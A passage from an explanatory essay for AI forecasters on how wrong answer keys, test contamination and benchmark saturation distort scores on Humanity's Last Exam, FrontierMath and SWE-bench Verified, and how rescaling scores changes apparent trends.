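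Reviewers also did not have to check a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions using both human experts and AI. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For example, the keyed answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson and expect it to be a solid.

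The exam's makers then did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as faulty. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each required.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each problem and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and experts chose or combined the best repairs, producing 1,143 revised questions. The experts could not settle whether the remaining 689 were valid.

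Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. The models' results give a better estimate. Scores on the text-only questions rose by about 7 to 10 points on average when the researchers switched to the revised exam. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 10 points overall and 38 points (from 14% to 52%) on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the test.

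This gives a rough ceiling for the original exam. If a perfectly competent system matched the old key on 14% of the changed questions, as GPT-5.2 did, its expected score would be 1 − 0.26 × 0.86, or about 78%. Faults among the 689 uncertain questions would lower this ceiling, but some repairs only fixed notation that a competent system might have understood anyway, which would raise it. In either case, extrapolating scores on the original exam towards 100% would have been a serious mistake.

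In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology for a widely used index of model ability, now includes HLE-Diamond and lists the original exam as a legacy test. Forecasters cannot simply join the scores from the two versions into one trend. GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher on the exam revised by Zhai and colleagues than on the original, entirely because of changes to the questions and the key.

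### Which questions an audit checks

The error rate an audit finds depends on how the auditors choose which questions to check. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 60 of them have wrong answer keys. The best system is marked wrong on 55 of those 60 and on 25 of the correctly keyed questions, so it scores 92%.

An auditor who checks 50 questions at random should find three wrong keys on average, but there is almost a one in five chance of finding one or none, which would put the estimated error rate at 2% or less. The sample will also include only about four of the 80 questions on which the system lost marks, too few to show that 55 of the 80 (69%) have a wrong key. A small random audit can therefore correctly report that most questions are sound but miss that most of the system's answers still marked wrong are correct.

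An auditor who checks only the 80 failed questions will find 55 wrong keys but may then overstate the problem. Wrong keys affect 69% of the failed questions but only 6% of the whole test. Dividing the 55 by all 1,000 questions gives 5.5%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the five wrong keys that the system matched. Vendrow and colleagues likewise call their own counts a lower bound, because they did not inspect questions that every model got right.

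For a forecaster, an audit of the failed questions is often more useful than an estimate of the error rate for the whole test. The system in this example can gain at most 25 more marks by answering sound questions correctly, so it can score above 94.5% only by matching wrong answers in the key. Estimating the error rate for the whole test also requires checking a random sample of the other questions and weighting each group by its size. Northcutt and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Their estimate rose from 6% to about 20% once experts had also checked images that an algorithm had not flagged as likely errors.

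A general review of a benchmark can miss wrong answer keys, as happened with Omni-MATH. For Omni-MATH-2, the revised version, a mathematician went through all 4,428 problems twice. The team edited 647 of them and marked 247 as unsuitable for the usual grading, for instance because they required a proof or a missing picture. The review checked whether each problem could be solved and graded, but not whether every key was right. When Ballon and colleagues later examined the 100 disagreements between judges, they found 14 more faults, including 11 wrong or incomplete keys. This 14% rate comes only from disputed answers, so it is weak evidence about the rest of Omni-MATH.

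### When errors raise the score

Wrong keys can also raise a system's score when its answers match them. With 6% wrong keys and a true accuracy of 92%, the observed score is 86.5% if the system never matches a wrong key, but 89.5% if it matches half of them. A forecaster would see three points of progress even though the system's accuracy hadn't changed. The apparent ceiling would also rise from 94% to 97%.

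A model can match a wrong answer key if the test questions and their keyed answers were in its training data. Gema and colleagues suspected this in two MMLU subjects, law and formal logic, where models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for formal logic but a less certain one for law, because the law questions often don't specify US law, and a model that assumes it will match the key without having seen it.

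Models can also learn labellers' habits. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on mislabelled photographs for which reviewers had agreed on a better label. The classifier that ranked first on the original labels fell to 29th on the corrected ones, and the last-placed one rose to first. The researchers suggested that larger models had learned regular mistakes in the labels, or that developers had favoured designs that did well on the faulty test. The rankings barely changed over the full test, so the effect was confined to a small share of the images.

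A score above 1 − e is a warning sign. If 6% of the keys are wrong and a system scores 96%, it must be matching at least a third of the wrong keys. A forecaster has to read the questions to find out why. One Omni-MATH problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem statement at a 2023 mathematics contest. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 gave the answer in the key.

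## Two misjudged ceilings: FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

Researchers overestimated the ceiling of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and underestimated that of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the FrontierMath problems, but over 40% had errors. OpenAI found faults in enough SWE-bench Verified tasks to imply a ceiling of about 84%, but a model scored 93.9% within months.

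### Thirty-two attempts at the same problems

Epoch AI originally tested models on 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and on 48 research-level problems in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The answer is usually a large integer or a complicated exact expression, so a model can almost never guess it.

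In October 2025 the best score in a single run of Tiers 1–3 was 29%. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to see how many it could solve with more tries. The measure is called pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N tries. If there are n problems and the model's chance of solving problem i in one try is pᵢ, the expected value is

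pass@N = (1/n) × Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N)

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. If it has no chance of solving the problem on any one try, more tries make no difference.

Forecasters are interested in pass@N because later models will probably solve reliably what current ones solve only occasionally. Some earlier evidence suggested that every doubling of N adds about the same number of points, which would bring the score close to 100% with enough tries. However, GPT-5's gains per doubling shrank as N grew.

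| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. If that pattern continued, 64 runs would add another half point and further runs would add nothing, so Epoch AI put GPT-5's limit below 50%. As a check, the researcher randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but it solved none of them.

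Epoch AI then pooled all 127 runs it had on file, which covered models from several developers. Together, these runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a web search tool, which solved 14 problems that no other model had.

Epoch AI estimated where this pooled figure would stop by extending the trends for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which added seven points, and assuming that more runs of the other models would add another six, for a total of about 70%. It attributed ten of the remaining 30 points to errors in the benchmark, deliberately allowing for more than its original estimate of 7%. That left about 20% of the problems, which the models of the time probably could not solve.

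Epoch AI described part of this as guesswork and warned that the curve might keep rising very slowly. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time, GPT-5 would need about 700 tries to have an even chance of solving it. The problem would look impossible after 32 tries or even 132.

A flat curve also doesn't show whether a problem is too hard or has a wrong answer key. In both cases, the model has almost no chance of being marked correct, even with another 100 tries.

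### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after people had checked the problems, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 42% had contained small but critical errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All models scored higher on the new version, though their ranking was similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the new leader, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3.

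Claude Fable 5 was newer than any model in the October analysis, so its score alone does not show that the earlier models could have solved more. The error rates, which Epoch AI puts at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, provide a better test. By the label-noise formula, the ceiling of the original Tiers 1–3 was 57% if models never matched a faulty key. Epoch AI makes the same assumption when it combines scores from 59 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It rescales the old FrontierMath scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%.

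By October 2025, models had solved exactly that share of the problems, 57%. About 125 of the 290 problems had errors, and 125 were unsolved. If the unsolved problems were the ones with errors, models had already solved every problem without errors at least once.

But the totals could be equal even if the two groups differed. For every faulty problem that some model had "solved", there would be a sound problem that no model had solved. If models had matched the answer key on 25 faulty problems, for example, 25 sound ones would have remained unsolved, about 9% of the test.

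Such matches were probably uncommon, because the answers are so hard to guess. Epoch AI describes a more typical case in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A public sample problem was worded incorrectly, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written rather than to the one its author meant to set.

Later scores on the original version are also consistent with the lower ceilings. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, and the highest Tier 4 score in AgentWiki's *Frontier Math* is 48%, for a Google system. However, these scores are weak evidence for the lower ceilings, since they would also be possible if the ceilings were higher.

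A stronger check is to compare one model's scores on both versions. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Dividing by the 60% ceiling predicts a score of 21% on the corrected version. Its actual score was 19.5%, or eight of 41 problems, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data. This is close to the prediction, but with so few problems, any score from about 10% to 30% would have been compatible with it.

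Most of the apparent limit was therefore probably label noise. The 70% estimate was too high for the original version, on which models could hardly have scored above 57%, but the conclusion drawn from it was too pessimistic about the models. If Epoch AI had known the true error rate, it would have had little reason to think that a fifth of the problems were too hard for the models.

Leaked answers are another possible reason for high scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to all 290 original problems in Tiers 1–3 and to the solutions of 237. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52%) than on those whose solutions Epoch AI held back (42%). On Tier 4, where Epoch AI held back 20 problems along with their solutions, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had (25%) than on those held back (55%), so there is no consistent sign that access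 helped. OpenAI's access also can't explain the score of Claude Fable 5, a competitor's model.

### A jump between versions

The correction also created a false jump in the trend, as the revision of Humanity's Last Exam did. The table shows leading Tier 4 scores as published and as a share of each version's ceiling, assuming ceilings of 60% for the original version and 100% for the corrected one. The GPT-5.2 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.5 Pro score comes from LLM Reference.

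| Date | Model | Version | Published score | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 21% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | 52% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | original | 40% | 66% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% | 88% |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 98% | 98% |

The published scores rise by nine points between January and April and then by 48 points in two months. The adjusted scores rise much more evenly, but they are still approximate because test conditions varied (for instance, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website) and each problem in the corrected set is worth 2.4 points.

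OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%). On the original version, an equally able model would have scored only about 59%, and scores would have seemed to be levelling off far below 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 at the end of September, so few if any of the corrected problems can still have errors that prevent a competent system from getting credit.

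### How tests grade a code fix

On SWE-bench Verified, the best scores were well above the ceiling that an audit had seemed to establish. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with, along with the code as it was before their fix, and writes a change to the code, known as a patch.

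A computer then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set already passed and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

The tests in the first set usually come from the programmers' own fix, so they may check details of that fix that the report never mentioned and reject a patch that solves the problem in another way. This fault was common in the original SWE-bench, published in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

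A year later the remaining error rate seemed low. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised it to 10%. Their final estimate was 5–10%, which implies a ceiling of 90–95%.

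OpenAI reached a very different figure in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

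In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the fix. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report had not mentioned, so a working patch without a function of that name would fail.

Another 26 tasks had tests that were too broad, because they checked for work not mentioned in the task description. In one case, the programmers had fixed three bugs at once in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covered only one of the bugs, but the tests checked all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

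If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, and all the others were sound, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best systems seemed to have less than three percentage points left to gain.

### Scores above the ceiling

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In a later card, it reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. At 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks in an average run. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model must have passed about 60 of the 82.

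One explanation is that the ceiling of 83.6% was too low because it treated every faulty task as impossible, whereas OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". A test that rejects many correct patches may still accept some, and a model that fixes a function thoroughly may also repair bugs that the task description doesn't mention.

The models may also have guessed each project's conventions correctly. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating a function called `get_annotation`. Such guesses are easier on this benchmark than in unfamiliar code, because nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django, and five projects account for over 80%. Writing code in the style of these projects is a useful skill, but it would help less in a company's private code.

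The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The projects, bug reports and fixes are all public, and Brand and Denain had already rated the risk of contamination as high. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

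OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 exchanges for each. GPT-5 had the official fix and could change its approach between exchanges, while another model checked that it had not given away too much. All three models reproduced at least some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmers' comment on it word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

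These examples prove that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish a count of affected tasks, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted may also be able to work it out. The `edit_only` case is better evidence that a model used what it remembered, though GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered the release notes, which a human programmer could also have read.

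### Anthropic's reply

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation. A Claude model compared each patch with the official fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised the fix. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program checked for copied comments. If either method flagged even one attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removed that task for all of them and recalculated the scores.

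Anthropic repeated this with stricter and looser thresholds. At its main setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Mythos Preview also scored 77.8% to Opus 4.6's 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI recommends as less contaminated.

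This is good evidence that the new model was a better programmer, but weaker evidence of how it passed the faulty tasks. A model that has memorised only the name of a function can write the rest of the patch itself, and Anthropic's method might not flag the result. Anthropic noted that when it put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Claude Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. It acknowledged that this would make sense if the new model had memorised some of the harder tasks.

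Whether a score of about 94% shows that the model passed faulty tasks depends on the share of SWE-bench Verified that the filter removed, and Anthropic's published range includes both 8% and 15%. If the filter removed 8%, 460 tasks remained, of which at most 418 were sound by OpenAI's count. The model would have passed roughly 432 tasks, including at least 14 faulty ones on which no memorisation was detected. If the filter removed 15%, 425 tasks remained. Nearly all of them could have been sound, so the model could have scored 94% without passing any faulty ones.

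One could test for memorisation directly by rewriting the tasks so that a remembered answer no longer works. Anthropic did something similar for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. After finding most of the questions and answers in its training data, it edited 100 items to change their correct answers. Three leading models scored higher on the changed items than on the originals, which suggests that memorisation had not helped them much. For SWE-bench Verified, one could rename the functions that the tests require, or state the requirement in the task and see how much the score rises.

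Without such a test, the evidence does not show how much each explanation contributed. Brand and Denain's range of 90–95% predicted the highest scores much better than the figure of 83.6%, but this does not prove that they counted the faults more accurately. Models that could recall the answers to faulty tasks would score above the ceiling whichever count was right. Epoch AI still quotes the estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes each project's later history from the test computer so that models cannot look up the official fix.

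A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had developed a way to convert SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons but had never published it. The benchmark seemed certain to saturate well below 100%, and while the saturation point was unknown, "the derived time horizons could really be anything". By the commenter's method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the 50% time horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours.

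## Saturated benchmarks and the appearance of slowing progress

When the leading models score close to a benchmark's ceiling, their scores almost stop rising, whether or not the models are still improving. Researchers then usually release a harder benchmark, on which the same models may score close to zero. Forecasters can misjudge the pace of progress from either score.

### Saturation and the human baseline

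*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its scores are approaching the ceiling and no longer reliably distinguish the top models. If the top models score about the same but are still well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. A new kind of model may end stagnation, as happened with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, according to slides about the study (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026).

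This definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human baseline long before a test is saturated. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best system in the 2022 Visual Question Answering Challenge, which asks questions about pictures, scored 84.3%, against a human baseline of about 80%. Better systems could still have scored higher, unless disagreement about the right answers limited the attainable score to about 84%. A test can also saturate before any model reaches the human baseline, if that baseline is an estimate above the highest attainable score.

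### Why small differences disappear

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions that its makers could have asked. If a model scores p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 95% on 500 questions extends 1.9 points either way. For a score of 93% on 198 questions, the size of the science test GPQA Diamond, it extends 3.6 points.

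The margin of error is smaller near the ceiling than in the middle of the range. But the differences between models shrink faster, because a model with a 5% error rate can't be beaten by more than five percentage points. The table compares the margin of error with the remaining error rate on a 500-question test.

| Score | Margin of error | Margin as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 points | 9% |
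| 80% | 3.5 points | 18% |
| 95% | 1.9 points | 38% |
| 99% | 0.9 points | 87% |

Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their totals, but often still not precise enough to show which model is better. Suppose one model gets 475 of the 500 questions right and another gets 480, with 15 questions that both get wrong. The first model then fails ten questions that the second gets right, and the second fails five that the first gets right. Two equally good models that differed on 15 questions would show a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

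### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They took most of them from the reports of major AI developers, and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

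index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is 1 when the five models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The researchers estimated the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Multilingual tests at first seemed to last longer than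 English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as about 22. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low saturation, even though the one-point gap would still be within the margin of error. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

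The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the researchers used the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. The finding on private tests is based on only four benchmarks, so classifying one of them differently would change the saturated share by 25 percentage points. Leaked questions may still speed up saturation, but the effect might not be detectable in such a small sample.

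Benchmark scores sometimes jump after a long flat period. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they sorted 1,079 curves of the best score over time by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump.

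Ott and colleagues suggest that a curve of benchmark scores may flatten because the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached the ceiling. The curve looks the same in all three cases, so a forecaster has to look at the wrong answers, or at how many teams still use the test, to tell them apart.

### A flat score is not a flat technology

Stanford HAI's April 2023 review of more than 50 benchmarks shows how easily saturation can look like a slowdown. Scores on most of the benchmarks had barely improved in the previous year, and the review's editors left some out of the report for that reason. The best score on the ImageNet photographs was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Vanessa Parli, a member of the committee that oversees the review, blamed the tests and called for more comprehensive ones. Google published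 PaLM and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but someone who saw only the charts could have concluded that AI had stalled that year.

The essay *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues more generally against using such charts to judge the speed of progress. A benchmark score is usually the share of a varied set of tasks that a model completes. This is good enough to rank models roughly or check whether they have reached a milestone. But a one-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of progress, so the shape of the curve depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers included.

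### Starting again from zero

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) compares the replacement of saturated tests by harder ones to the mythical snake that eats its own tail. John Pavlus writes in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that new benchmarks now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity". Makers of a successor test often keep only the questions that current models fail, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. This leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but it also affects the starting score and the rate of improvement that follows.

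Suppose experts write 1,000 questions at seven levels of difficulty, with 400 at level 1, then 300, 150, 80, 40, 20 and 10 at levels 2 to 7. The best model in year 0 correctly answers every question up to level 3 and none above it, and the best model gains one level each year. The table shows the scores on the full set and on a successor test made of the 150 questions that the year 0 model failed.

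| Year | Level of best model | Full set | Successor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 85% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 93% | 53% |
| 2 | 5 | 97% | 80% |
| 3 | 6 | 99% | 93% |
| 4 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

The models improved by exactly one level each year, but on the full set their progress seems to be slowing, with gains of eight, four, two and one points. On the successor test, the same models start at zero and gain 53 points in a year. A straight line through the first two scores on that test would reach 100% before the end of year 2, about two years too early.

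In this simple case, the successor test adds no information. Its score is

successor score = 1 − (error on the full set now) / (error on the full set at selection)

In year 1 that is 1 − 7/15, or 53%. The successor magnifies the last 15 points of the old scale, which makes small differences easier to see but also makes the models look weak again.

The early slope is steep because the experts wrote more questions just beyond the model's reach than far beyond it. If all 150 questions had been at level 7, the score would have stayed at zero for three years and then jumped to 100%. A forecaster extrapolating from those three years would have expected no progress.

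Chance also produces a false rise in scores, because real models sometimes fail questions that they can usually answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 questions, a 50% chance on each of another 300, and no chance on the last 200. On its first attempt, it should fail about 50, 150 and 200 questions from the three groups, or 400 in total. If the makers keep only those 400 for a new test, the model's recorded score on it is zero. If the model then retakes those questions, it should get 45 of the first group and 75 of the second right, scoring 30% without having improved.

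A rival model that wasn't used to select the questions may score higher still. If it is just as good overall but its failures are unrelated to the first model's, it should score 60% on the new test, as it would on the full set. In practice, models tend to fail the same questions, as Epoch AI found on FrontierMath, so the rival would probably score between 30% and 60%. If it came out a few months later, its score would look like rapid progress.

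Test makers can remove the part of the disadvantage that is due to chance by rerunning the model used to select the questions and publishing its second score as the starting point. That model would still be at a disadvantage, because the test is made up of questions it did badly on. Selecting questions with several companies' models spreads the disadvantage more evenly, but the filter still raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

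### Whether saturation matters

In a May 2026 podcast, two benchmark developers at Epoch AI argued that saturation is less alarming than it seems. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, pointed out that careful work can still produce a lasting test. Experts wrote GPQA's science questions in 2023 and tested them on one another, and by Burnham's estimate models did not saturate the benchmark until the winter of 2025. It remained unsaturated even after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which immediately saturated some mathematics benchmarks.

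Burnham also thinks a test can be useful even if models saturate it the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. As long as people can find a practical task that AI still fails after half a day of trying, they can make a benchmark out of it. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer on the team, accepts that harder tests cost more to make, but expects people to pay more for them as AI becomes more powerful and its limits matter more.

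Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) suggests where to find such tasks. The older tests used only text, were easy to grade, and posed problems that human experts could solve within hours but AI could not. Dropping any one of these features leaves room for harder tests. For example, Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

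The concern is that benchmarks are becoming less able to show the upper limit of what AI can do. A model that fails nearly every task of a certain kind probably can't do such work yet, but passing nearly every task shows only a minimum level of ability. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't show how well it would do on harder problems.

This matters for safety because AI developers partly justify releasing a model by showing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the tasks METR used to measure time horizons. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours because there were too few tasks left that the model could not do. The model had also saturated Anthropic's tests for automating research work. To decide whether it could replace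 an entry-level researcher, Anthropic asked 16 of its own staff, who said it could not.

Longer tasks would restore the upper limit for a while, but they are slow and expensive to produce. Two specialists each attempting 50 tasks of 32 hours would need 3,200 hours in total, not counting the time to write the tasks. Understanding AI, a newsletter, adds that tasks lasting weeks or months are hard to grade because people often disagree about whether the work was done well, even when a person did it.

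Epoch AI's experience somewhat supports this concern. Adamczewski designed MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, to be very hard for AI. Before its release, models could already do many of its early tasks, including rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

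The two positions are compatible, because researchers can keep learning a great deal about AI from new tests even if none stays hard long enough to rule out a dangerous ability. But some of the proposed replacements are poorly suited to forecasting human-level performance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, for example, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so it has no human score for a trend to cross. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, avoid this problem because people can set a baseline that models can then exceed by a wide margin.

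Benchmarks that saturate quickly also give forecasters fewer useful scores. If scores go from near zero to near the ceiling in a year, only the few models released that year are of much use for estimating the trend, and the next benchmark has a different difficulty and starts a new curve. Epoch AI's capability scale is one attempt to connect these curves.

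## Changing the scale: odds, error halvings and task length

A forecaster can avoid the ceiling by converting scores to a scale that has none, such as the logit, the number of times the error has halved, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. The conversion adds no information about the models, but the same results can look like a stall, steady progress or a sudden jump depending on the scale.

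### One set of results on several scales

Consider a task of k steps, all of which have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake on one step has no effect on the others, its chance of completing the task is

success = p^k

Over 100 steps, a model that is right 99% of the time per step succeeds on 37% of tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds on 90%. One can also ask how long a task each model completes half the time. Setting p^k to 0.5 gives

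k = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. A gain of less than one percentage point per step has made the manageable task ten times as long.

The table follows a series of models whose error per step halves every year.

| Year | Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Logit of success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
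| 0 | 92% | 0.02% | −8.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 96% | 1.7% | −4.1 | 17 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | −1.9 | 34 |
| 3 | 99% | 37% | −0.5 | 69 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 61% | 0.4 | 138 |
| 5 | 99.75% | 78% | 1.3 | 277 |
| 6 | 99.875% | 88% | 2.0 | 554 |

Success per step rises by four points in the first year and by an eighth of a point in the last, so progress seems to be ending. Success over 100 steps is close to zero for a year and then climbs from 2% to 61% in three years. The number of steps that can be completed with a 50% success rate doubles every year, so its logarithm follows a straight line.

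The logit straightens only a logistic curve, and p^k produces a different shape. Here the logit rises by more than four units in the first year and by less than one in the last, so a forecaster who used it would have seen a slowdown.

### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

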